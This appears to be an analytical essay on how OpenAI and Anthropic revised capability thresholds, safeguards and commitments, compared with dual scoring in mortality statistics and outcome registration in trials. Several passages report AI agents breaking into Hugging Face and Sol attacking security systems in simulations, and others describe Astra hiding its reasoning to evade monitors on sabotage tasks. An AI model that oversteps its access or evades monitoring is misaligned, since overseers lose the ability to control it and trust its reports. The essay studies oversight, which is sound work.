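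The critics have a better argument, based on an appendix in which OpenAI lists five claims it could use to satisfy the misalignment requirement. One is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a set of evaluations of long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, this claim would be almost useless, because the requirement would apply only to models that have long-range autonomy, and OpenAI couldn't make the claim about those models. When it wrote the appendix, OpenAI seems to have assumed that the requirement applies whether or not a model has long-range autonomy, and that lacking it is one way to meet the requirement.

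(A second table has an entry for long-range autonomy itself, which calls for a misalignment report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any category. Readers can take this to mean that a model needs both the autonomy and the capability, or that every High model needs a report, so it doesn't settle the argument.)

On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy before using it widely inside the company, whereas on OpenAI's reading it had no obligation until somebody found that the model had autonomy. The difference matters because OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and on the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

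Some evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in testing that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Neither fact shows that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out an attack without direction. The government's testers were experts using it to look for bugs, and a model that can work for a long time may still need human direction. But without a robust test, OpenAI's lack of evidence for autonomy is not strong evidence that the model lacked it.

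In the same system card, OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable way to rule that out either. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the misalignment safeguards would have applied on either reading.

The clarification test depends on how the requirement applies to a model with High cyber capability, in wide internal use, whose autonomy hasn't been established. The text favours the critics' view that the requirement covered such a model, but OpenAI's reading has enough support that the case isn't clear. The claim that OpenAI followed its framework in February is therefore indeterminate. If the critics' reading is right, the claim is false, judging by OpenAI's own description of its monitoring. On OpenAI's reading, the claim depends on the model's lack of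 autonomy, which the company couldn't robustly test, so neither reading gives much reason to believe it.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the rule earlier. In November 2025, it said in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold in the near future. That gave it about three months to review the requirement before it applied. OpenAI could also have changed the requirement under California's law. As Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out, the law lets a company choose its own plan and amend it when necessary, provided that it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Anthropic had drawn the same lesson in its 2024 review. It had replaced some of the tests named in its policy without being sure whether that required an amendment, and it said it would try to clarify ambiguities proactively in future.

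### After the complaint

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't comment on investigations, including whether one existed. Its reply therefore gave the public no official interpretation of the disputed row.

OpenAI had promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document now serves as the company's framework under California's law. Its second tier for cyberattacks repeats most of the old definition of High. But the table of tiers has no column for safeguards, and in the mitigations section OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures that suit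 the model and the deployment. Autonomy and deception now belong to a separate category, loss of control, and OpenAI describes most of that category's tiers as exploratory.

The new document would make it harder for a critic to bring the same complaint about a later model, because neither the table nor the section on mitigations contains a specific requirement like the one in dispute. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex still has to be judged by the text in force in February.

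The argument came back in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Johnston told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. If so, the misalignment requirement applied to them even on the reading that OpenAI had defended in February. (Other critics argued that the attack met OpenAI's Critical level as well.)

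The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released, so it doesn't refute what OpenAI said about GPT-5.3-Codex. It is still unclear what that older model could do in February. By August, though, OpenAI had changed its monitoring. It announced that it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and that its monitors could trigger a response to interrupt dangerous activity. The monitoring it described in February could only detect such activity afterwards.

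### Treated as crossed, as a precaution

OpenAI was more careful with the cyber threshold itself. It tested GPT-5.3-Codex on professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. It was the first model to reach the required score on all three. OpenAI considers these scores necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder. OpenAI therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

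The scores show why a firm verdict would have been rash. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High because it wasn't consistent enough. The test associated with consistency is the one on web applications, where the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 runs, and 3% of that is

0.03 × 102 ≈ 3

A difference of three runs could easily be luck. If this test was the reason one model was placed below the threshold and the other above it, the evidence hardly justifies the distinction.

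A precautionary designation protects people from a false all-clear, in which a developer declares a model to be below a threshold that it has really crossed. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, H the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

p × H > C

If H were 50 times C, for example, the safeguards would be worthwhile whenever p was above 2%. A developer can therefore reasonably treat a model as High while believing that it probably isn't. The phrase "treated as High" means only that the developer thought the possibility was worth guarding against.

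With this designation, OpenAI no longer claims that its model is below High, though no evidence has refuted that claim, and it doesn't claim that the model has reached High either. The three tests can only show that a model is below High, which it is if it fails any of them. A model that passes all three may or may not have reached High. More models will pass all three as they improve, and to tell whether those models have reached High, OpenAI would need other evidence, such as attacks by human experts or expensive studies by outside evaluators.

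Such studies are still useful once the safeguards are in place, because a developer that never finds out when its models became High has less to go on when it estimates how far they are from the next level. The developer could also more easily drop the safeguards later, on the grounds that nobody had shown the model to be High. The precaution helps only to the extent that the developer applies everything the threshold calls for. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI applied the safeguards against misuse but left out the disputed ones against misalignment.

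A developer can also take precautions first and keep gathering evidence. OpenAI did this with Astra, reaching a definite verdict 25 days after it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Anthropic could similarly have treated Mythos 5 as over CB-2 and applied the wider protections while it worked out how large the uplift was. That would have protected people whichever wording was right, but Anthropic would still have needed to score Mythos 5 under the old wording to support its claim that it had only clarified the threshold.

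## Changing the safeguards a threshold requires

When a developer says "we apply the required safeguards", it is comparing two lists. Let M be the safeguards it has in place and R the safeguards that its policy requires for its current models. The claim is true if everything in R is also in M:

R ⊆ M

A developer can comply with the safeguard requirements for a capability threshold either by adding the safeguards it lacks or by removing them from the requirements. An outsider who hears only that the developer complies can't tell which it did.

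Suppose the robot firm's policy requires a human escort for any robot that travels faster than 15 km/h. The firm builds a faster robot but can't hire enough escorts, so a week before the launch it changes the requirement from an escort to a remote operator. On launch day it can truthfully say that it takes every precaution its policy requires for fast robots. The threshold is still 15 km/h, and nobody disputes that the new robot exceeds it. Remote operators may be just as good, but the firm never showed that it could meet its original standard.

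### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic described in detail the ASL-2 safeguards for the models it already had and the ASL-3 safeguards for more dangerous ones. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on for higher levels. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this meant defining the thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations" before training any ASL-3 model.

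Anthropic withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic would otherwise have had to keep the promise when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, less than eight weeks later.

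An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and it had already announced that Opus 4 didn't need that standard. But a capability threshold only determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, not what those safeguards are. In its February 2026 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

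Anthropic seems to have broken its promise as worded in 2023, at least on the warning-sign evaluations, since Obsolete reports that the May 2025 policy didn't include them. Anthropic publicly explained the withdrawal in the policy's change log and in a marked-up copy of the text, but didn't explicitly flag it on its main page of updates.

The promise had also made it possible to test the broader claim that Anthropic's preparations were a level ahead of its models. Once there was no deadline for ASL-4, nobody could show that Anthropic was late.

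### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

ASL-3 includes a security standard against the theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the standard has to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. The amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision on its page of updates.

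The new standard covers only some of the attackers that the old one did, so a company could meet it without meeting the old one. If an engineer with privileged access had stolen the weights on 13 May, the theft would have been evidence that Anthropic fell short of ASL-3, but the same theft two days later might not have been.

How much the change matters depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders. Critics understood the term to cover anyone with some access to the systems that process model weights, and outsiders don't know whether that means a few people or most of the technical staff. If most of the technical staff count, the exclusion also makes it harder to trust the protection against ordinary criminals, who often get in by taking over an employee's account.

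Anthropic gave a reason for each of the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. Amateurs could cause a catastrophe with a model's help mainly if many of them had an unguarded version. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all of the model's filters, than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. With automated AI research, it mainly worried that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

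The first reason is fairly good, though a model stolen for its commercial value could also leak to many people. The second is weaker. If a model can do much of a researcher's work, a thief could use it to speed up a rival developer that takes fewer precautions. Neither reason explains why Anthropic made the change in the week before the standard first applied.

There is no evidence that Anthropic was out of compliance before the amendment. It may, for example, have been using temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep up. But as far as the public record shows, no one has tested the claim that it met the ASL-3 security standard as it stood on 13 May.

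Anthropic was more careful about the threshold than about the standard. It hadn't established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes launching the model under that standard as erring on the side of caution. But this precaution covered fewer attackers than it would have nine days earlier.

The current policy again covers malicious insiders, at the threshold for automated AI research. A developer at that threshold should be able to argue that even employees with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but doesn't promise to achieve it alone.

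### A missed deadline and an unmeasured margin

Anthropic's decision in October 2024 to extend its evaluation interval had a similar but smaller effect. The claim that Anthropic never exceeds three months was false for one round, which it finished three days late. Its later statements that it is on schedule refer to the longer interval, so they don't show whether it stays within three months.

The same review disclosed a more important gap. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin of six times between a tested model and a dangerous one, measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic was to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that had just passed with the full margin would therefore, at its next test, still have had a factor of

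6 / 4 = 1.5

to spare. But Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

It replaced the figure with a general requirement to informally estimate how further progress would affect a model's abilities. This was better than continuing to promise a margin it couldn't measure. The change also means the old claim of a sixfold margin was never tested in that area, and readers can no longer do the calculation above.

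### The end of the implied pause

The largest change came with version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. As Williams and Freund point out, this implied that Anthropic would pause if it didn't have those measures. Version 3.0 drops that language.

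It also divides the old list of required safeguards into one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The higher security standards moved to the second list. One of them, Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, so nearly everything it removed from R was not yet in M.

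Under its old policy, Anthropic claimed that it wouldn't deploy a model with unacceptable risks, so calling a model's risk unacceptable and releasing it anyway would have contradicted that claim. Anthropic no longer makes the claim. It could now publish a report that describes a model's risk as high, explain why it is releasing the model anyway, and still be following its policy. The old claim was never tested while it was in force, because Anthropic never said that it had reached the point where it would have to pause.

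In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. Its 2025 policy had required security beyond ASL-3 once AI dramatically accelerated progress. No one can determine whether Anthropic would have met that requirement, because the company never clearly defined what came after ASL-3. If it had kept its 2023 promise, outsiders could at least have compared its security with a written standard.

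### OpenAI's duties at the Critical level

OpenAI has set out its duties at the Critical level in two ways. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to score each model twice on the same tests, once without safeguards and once with them. In April 2025 it dropped the second score and began to judge a model's abilities separately from the adequacy of its safeguards.

| Framework | What OpenAI said it would do |
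|---|---|
| December 2023 | Release a model only if its score with safeguards is "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that score is "high" or lower |
| April 2025 | At the Critical level, halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and minimise the risk during development as well as after release |

The 2025 duty is stricter in one respect, because OpenAI has to halt even if its existing safeguards work well. But no test score determines when the halt can end. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, objected that the sections on safeguards don't generally state how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

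The duty first mattered in August 2026. OpenAI had already slowed down in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let them resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused all internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

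Other work on Astra continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that some training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads were still paused. The company restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

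This was a slowdown, not a complete halt. OpenAI could argue that the duty began only when it designated Astra Critical, by which time its safeguards were ready, or that the requirements it set in August were the Critical standard. A critic could reply that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as soon as it couldn't rule that level out, and that the same caution would have started the duty on 7 August. The critic could add that OpenAI had published its High standard in an appendix to the framework, but described the new controls while it was still rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

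The framework doesn't settle when the duty begins or what counts as specifying a standard, so there is no definite answer to whether OpenAI met its own requirements at the Critical level. The 2023 rule would have been easier to apply, because someone could have rerun the dangerous-capability tests on Astra with its safeguards on and checked whether the score was "medium" or lower.

OpenAI did publish some related evidence. In its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths. That is a large improvement, but it isn't the score the 2023 rule called for, and an attacker can try more than once.

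### After the Hugging Face breach

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the breach. But the agents involved were running in an evaluation. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and didn't monitor everywhere a model could use tools. The company could therefore have had every safeguard it required for its products in place while its agents attacked another company from a test environment.

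OpenAI has since extended the requirements to cover that gap. Besides monitoring every use of Astra with tools, it must now monitor all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

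With these changes OpenAI added to both R and M, so its claim to apply the required safeguards is now more demanding. But a safeguard can become less useful while the requirement stays the same. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The statement "We monitor every use of Astra with tools" could be true even if the monitoring catches less than it did with Sol.

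Astra seems less likely than Sol to misbehave. OpenAI built a simulation in which a model faced its hardest hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A model that rarely misbehaves needs less monitoring, but OpenAI designed this test with the earlier breach in mind, so it is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

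### Requirements that depend on competitors

A company can also write a policy under which its requirements fall without further edits. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). A model that falls short of OpenAI's requirements could then meet them days later because of a competitor's release.

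Anthropic has had a clause of this kind since its first policy, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has started from modest safeguards and raised them under certain conditions, rather than starting from demanding ones that it could lower if others didn't follow.

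Those conditions concern "highly capable" models, the ones that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic promises to delay such a model if necessary when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk. If H means that a model is highly capable, L that Anthropic has evidence of a lead, and S that it has evidence of safe competitors, then the duty to delay applies when

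H ∧ (L ∨ S)

is true. In a close race with even one careless competitor, both L and S are false and Anthropic has no duty to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. Outsiders will rarely be able to show that Anthropic broke this promise, because they would have to know what evidence it had about its competitors. Anthropic itself expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

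These clauses replace absolute risk with marginal risk as the measure. **Absolute risk** is the danger that remains after a developer applies its safeguards. **Marginal risk** is the danger its model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. Marginal risk is often the right measure for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can use an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

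But the sum of many marginal risks can be misleading. Imagine that three companies each offer a model that can guide an attacker through the same weapon recipe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% if none of the models is available and 6% if at least one is. Each company can work out its own marginal risk by comparing the world with all three models to the world with only the other two:

6% − 6% = 0

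All three companies in this example can truthfully say that they add nothing to the danger, though together they have raised it by five percentage points. If their requirements depend only on marginal risk, each could meet them without any safeguards.

Anthropic's policy limits this somewhat. The company says it will acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules prevent the company from reporting only that the marginal risk is zero, though they don't lower the risk itself.

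### Why a developer might weaken its duties

One argument for weaker duties is that expensive ones discourage a developer from declaring a threshold crossed. Let C be the cost of the duties, q the chance that outsiders discover an undeclared crossing, and L the loss the developer would then suffer. A developer that cared only about money would declare the crossing if

C < q × L

Suppose L is $400 million and q is 20%, so the right-hand side is $80 million. The developer would then stay silent if the duties cost $100 million, but declare if they cost $50 million. The lighter duties would protect the public more, because the heavier ones would never take effect.

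The incentive is strongest when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic reports that the evidence often is unclear. Its models pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

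This argument doesn't show that lighter duties are the best remedy. In the example, an outside assessor who raised the chance of discovery to 50% would raise the right-hand side to $200 million, and the developer would declare even with the heavier duties. Developers also don't always act on the incentive. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 before it was sure it had to. OpenAI designated Astra Critical despite the duty to halt, although it did so only when it was ready to call its safeguards sufficient, and by then the designation was much less of a burden.

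Anthropic's second argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is plausible if the competitors are close behind and less careful. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not arisen when it changed its policy, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

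Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that a leading company considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

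The remaining argument is about honesty. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. Using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. They prefer dropping the commitment and explaining why to keeping commitments that the company won't follow in practice.

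Anthropic also mentions a fourth option that it rejected, which was to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy. That would have been an immunizing move, because Anthropic could have kept saying that it met the standard for each new level, and the old names would have made the standard seem as strict as ever. Dropping the commitment openly hurt its reputation more but gave readers a more accurate picture.

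### The people who relied on the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but he grants that readers could easily have thought the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast". Some employees may have encouraged that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls that in almost every conversation he had about the policy, Anthropic staff called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

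In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, which he thinks was much better than silently breaking the commitments later. He still holds that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. In his view, a company that is right to abandon a promise isn't exempt from the consequences of having made it. He adds that essentially none of the critics want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would.

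The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. Candour tells people what to expect from now on, but it can't give back what they did while they believed the old promise, such as taking a job at Anthropic or arguing that companies could regulate themselves. It seems reasonable to accept the revision and also to put less weight on the company's next voluntary commitment. (thezvi goes further and says that only statements of intent are left. That is a little too strong, since Anthropic still commits itself to maintaining ASL-3 protections and publishing Risk Reports.)

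Critics of the 2025 footnote made a different objection, that when a company weakens a requirement just before it applies, people have no time to understand the change and respond. A published policy is useful partly because people can read it in advance and press for something better. But a developer often learns what a danger looks like only when it gets close, so even an unbiased developer would sometimes revise its rules late.

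That defence works only if the developer explains what it has recently learned. Anthropic's reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders concerned how amateurs get hold of models and how AI might sabotage research, and it could have given both a year earlier. Version 3.0 is easier to defend, because Anthropic published it more than eight months before declaring that it had met the research threshold. But the company's own rules don't guarantee any notice, because they require it to publish a new version of the policy only by the day that version takes effect.

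### A correction that raised the risk

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards that led it to raise an earlier risk estimate. The Next Web reported that the company had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. Such filters are a central part of the ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic kept the definition and corrected its estimate. R still included the filters, but M was smaller than Anthropic had thought, so any earlier claim that the filters covered all of these chats is false. Anthropic could have tried to leave its estimate alone by describing the contractors as trusted, because its ASL-3 protections allow trusted users to be exempt from the filters if other controls are in place.

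The disclosure is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't bend every definition in its own favour, though outsiders hear only about the gaps a company finds and chooses to report. It also fits the reporting system that replaced the implied pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as its last Risk Report described them or to report noteworthy deviations and their effect on the risk. Anthropic therefore has less reason to hide a gap, because a gap it reports needn't count as a breach of its policy. This also meant that Anthropic could still say it had followed its policy after millions of chats had gone unfiltered, and readers had to look at the risk estimate to see that anything had gone wrong.

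## How to change a definition and keep the old claim testable

Outsiders usually can't score evidence under an old definition, because the organisation that changed the definition also holds the records. That organisation can score the same evidence under both definitions and publish both results, which is called dual scoring. Health statisticians have done this for decades.

### Counting the same deaths twice

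Governments sort deaths by cause using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which is revised about every ten years. In 1999, the United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for classifying deaths. A switch like this can suddenly raise the number of deaths recorded for a disease, even if no more people are dying of it.

To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took about 1.85 million American death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause of death i, they divided the new count by the old one to get a comparability ratio:

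C(i) = D(i, ICD-10) / D(i, ICD-9)

For septicemia, or blood poisoning, this was

21,258 / 17,791 = 1.1949

Classifying the same deaths under ICD-10 instead of ICD-9 increased the number attributed to septicemia by nearly 20%. Part of the reason is probably that ICD-10 counts septic shock as septicemia, while ICD-9 put it among ill-defined conditions. The count for viral hepatitis fell by about a sixth, with a ratio of ICD-10 to ICD-9 deaths of 0.8343.

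To compare 1998 with 1999, the CDC, the US public health agency, multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio. Suppose a state recorded 1,000 deaths from septicemia in 1998 and 1,150 in 1999. The adjusted figure for 1998 is about 1,195, so deaths from septicemia fell by about 4%, even though the recorded number rose by 15%.

A ratio shows only the net effect of a change. Anderson and colleagues warn that a ratio of 1.00 may mean that a cause gained as many deaths as it lost. This matters more for safety claims than for mortality trends. If the robot firm redefined "serious" to exclude five broken bones and include five near misses, the ratio would be 1, and the firm could say that the new definition had made no difference. It would need to publish how it classified each event under both definitions, not just the totals.

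A ratio also may not apply to every group. The CDC cautions against using the national ratios for particular ages, races or sexes, because the mix of causes differs between them. Likewise, a developer that calculated a ratio from its chatbot's incidents couldn't assume the same ratio held for its coding agent.

The hardest cases may also be missing. Software did most of the second coding but rejected about a fifth of the certificates. Staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand when the report came out, so the published ratios were preliminary, and some rare causes of death had none. An AI developer that used software to reclassify its incidents would probably have the same trouble with the most unusual ones, which may matter most.

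### GPT-5 before and after a change of tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) did something similar for AI models. A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, so when METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 in January 2026, it also reran earlier models. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, though the model was the same. The estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

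Mixing the two series can easily lead to errors. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model than GPT-5, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 on the new ones. Its horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones, but dividing its new figure by GPT-5's old one would give 2.3.

Publishing both results also shows that a single estimate may not be enough to settle a claim. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5's horizon were 68 to 281 minutes on the old tasks and 117 to 480 minutes on the new ones. Both include three hours, so neither result establishes whether the horizon was under three hours, even though the estimate was below three hours on the old tasks and above it on the new ones.

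METR had changed its testing software at the same time, which could also have affected the results. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and found that the software explained relatively little of the change. An organisation that changes a definition and a measuring method together should separate their effects in the same way.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software around them, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Scoring under both the old and new definitions is therefore easiest before an organisation retires the old system or throws away its records.

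METR also concedes that the new tasks measure a slightly different quantity, but considers the better suite worth the change. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the enlarged suite was already nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could do almost everything in it. An old definition can remain clear even after its test can no longer distinguish between models.

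(In March METR also corrected its statistical model, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how such choices affect the estimates.)

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Dual scoring shows what a change did to the result, but not whether somebody chose the new definition because of the result. Medical researchers try to prevent this by fixing their definitions in advance. Before a trial begins, they register its outcomes, the measurements by which they will judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. If they could choose afterwards among 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that a useless drug would appear to work on at least one of them would be

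1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Leading medical journals have required trials to be registered since 2005. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford set up a project called COMPare to check whether researchers kept to their registered outcomes, and published the results in the journal *Trials* in 2019. They checked every trial published in five leading medical journals during six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes reported in each paper with those in a protocol written before the trial or, if none was public, in the registry. COMPare accepted a changed outcome if the researchers disclosed the change in the paper.

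Only nine of the 67 trials had reported their outcomes correctly. In total, researchers had left out 354 outcomes they had specified in advance and added 357 new ones without saying so. COMPare wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials, and they published 23 of the letters after a median delay of 99 days. *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The BMJ* published all of theirs and *The Lancet* published most, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The editors of *Annals* disputed the method, arguing that registry entries can be less complete than a trial's full protocol. Their objection is fair, since only 29 of the trials had a public protocol from before they began.

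Registration didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, even in journals that required it, but it did allow COMPare to catch them. It may also have prevented some false successes. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials published before 2000 had found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, after registration had become normal. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

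AI developers have a reason to be wary of specifying their tests in advance. When Anthropic stopped doing this in 2024, it argued that predefined tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. But a developer can still set the standard for passing in advance, even if it chooses the test later.

Anthropic did this for one of its safety goals in February 2026. It committed to building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards people for getting past its filters. The test was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'. In October it announced that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

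Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the February wording, so readers can compare it with the result. The goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons, but the announcement describes a comparison only for biological weapons. This may not matter much, and Anthropic has promised a fuller account, but nobody could have noticed the difference if the company had deleted the old wording. The goal was also vague, which left Anthropic a good deal of discretion over what counted as more substantial.

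### Redlines, change logs and old goals

A redline, a copy of a document with the changes marked, is the simplest way to publish a new definition. Anthropic links to redlines for several versions of its policy, but its page listed none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite that dropped the junior-researcher threshold and the implied pause. The policy's change log covers that rewrite in two sentences, one of which links to an announcement. A redline of a complete rewrite might well have been unreadable, and a table matching each old commitment with whatever replaced it would have been more useful. Readers had to rely on others, such as Williams and Freund, for something like that table.

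A redline shows which words have changed but not which models or events the definition now includes or excludes as a result. It also helps only those who open it, so people who read only Anthropic's main page of updates could easily have missed that the company had dropped its promise to define ASL-4.

An archive of old goals can show whether a retired goal was met. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives each safety goal's earlier wording, target date and outcome. Anthropic had planned, by 1 October 2026, to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were well aligned. On 19 October it retired the larger goal that included this one and acknowledged that its red-teaming had been less extensive than intended. With the old text and the admission side by side, readers can see that Anthropic hadn't fully met this part of the goal, even though the goal was called "retired" rather than "missed".

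The archive also records that on 5 May, ten days before the first phase of a security project was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline to 30 September. It said it was moving people to more urgent security work. In its roadmap of current goals (Anthropic, 2026), the company says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out. Readers can compare that promise with the reasons in the archive, though they can't check whether those reasons are true. Williams and Freund welcome the roadmap for its transparency but note that it still depends largely on self-reporting.

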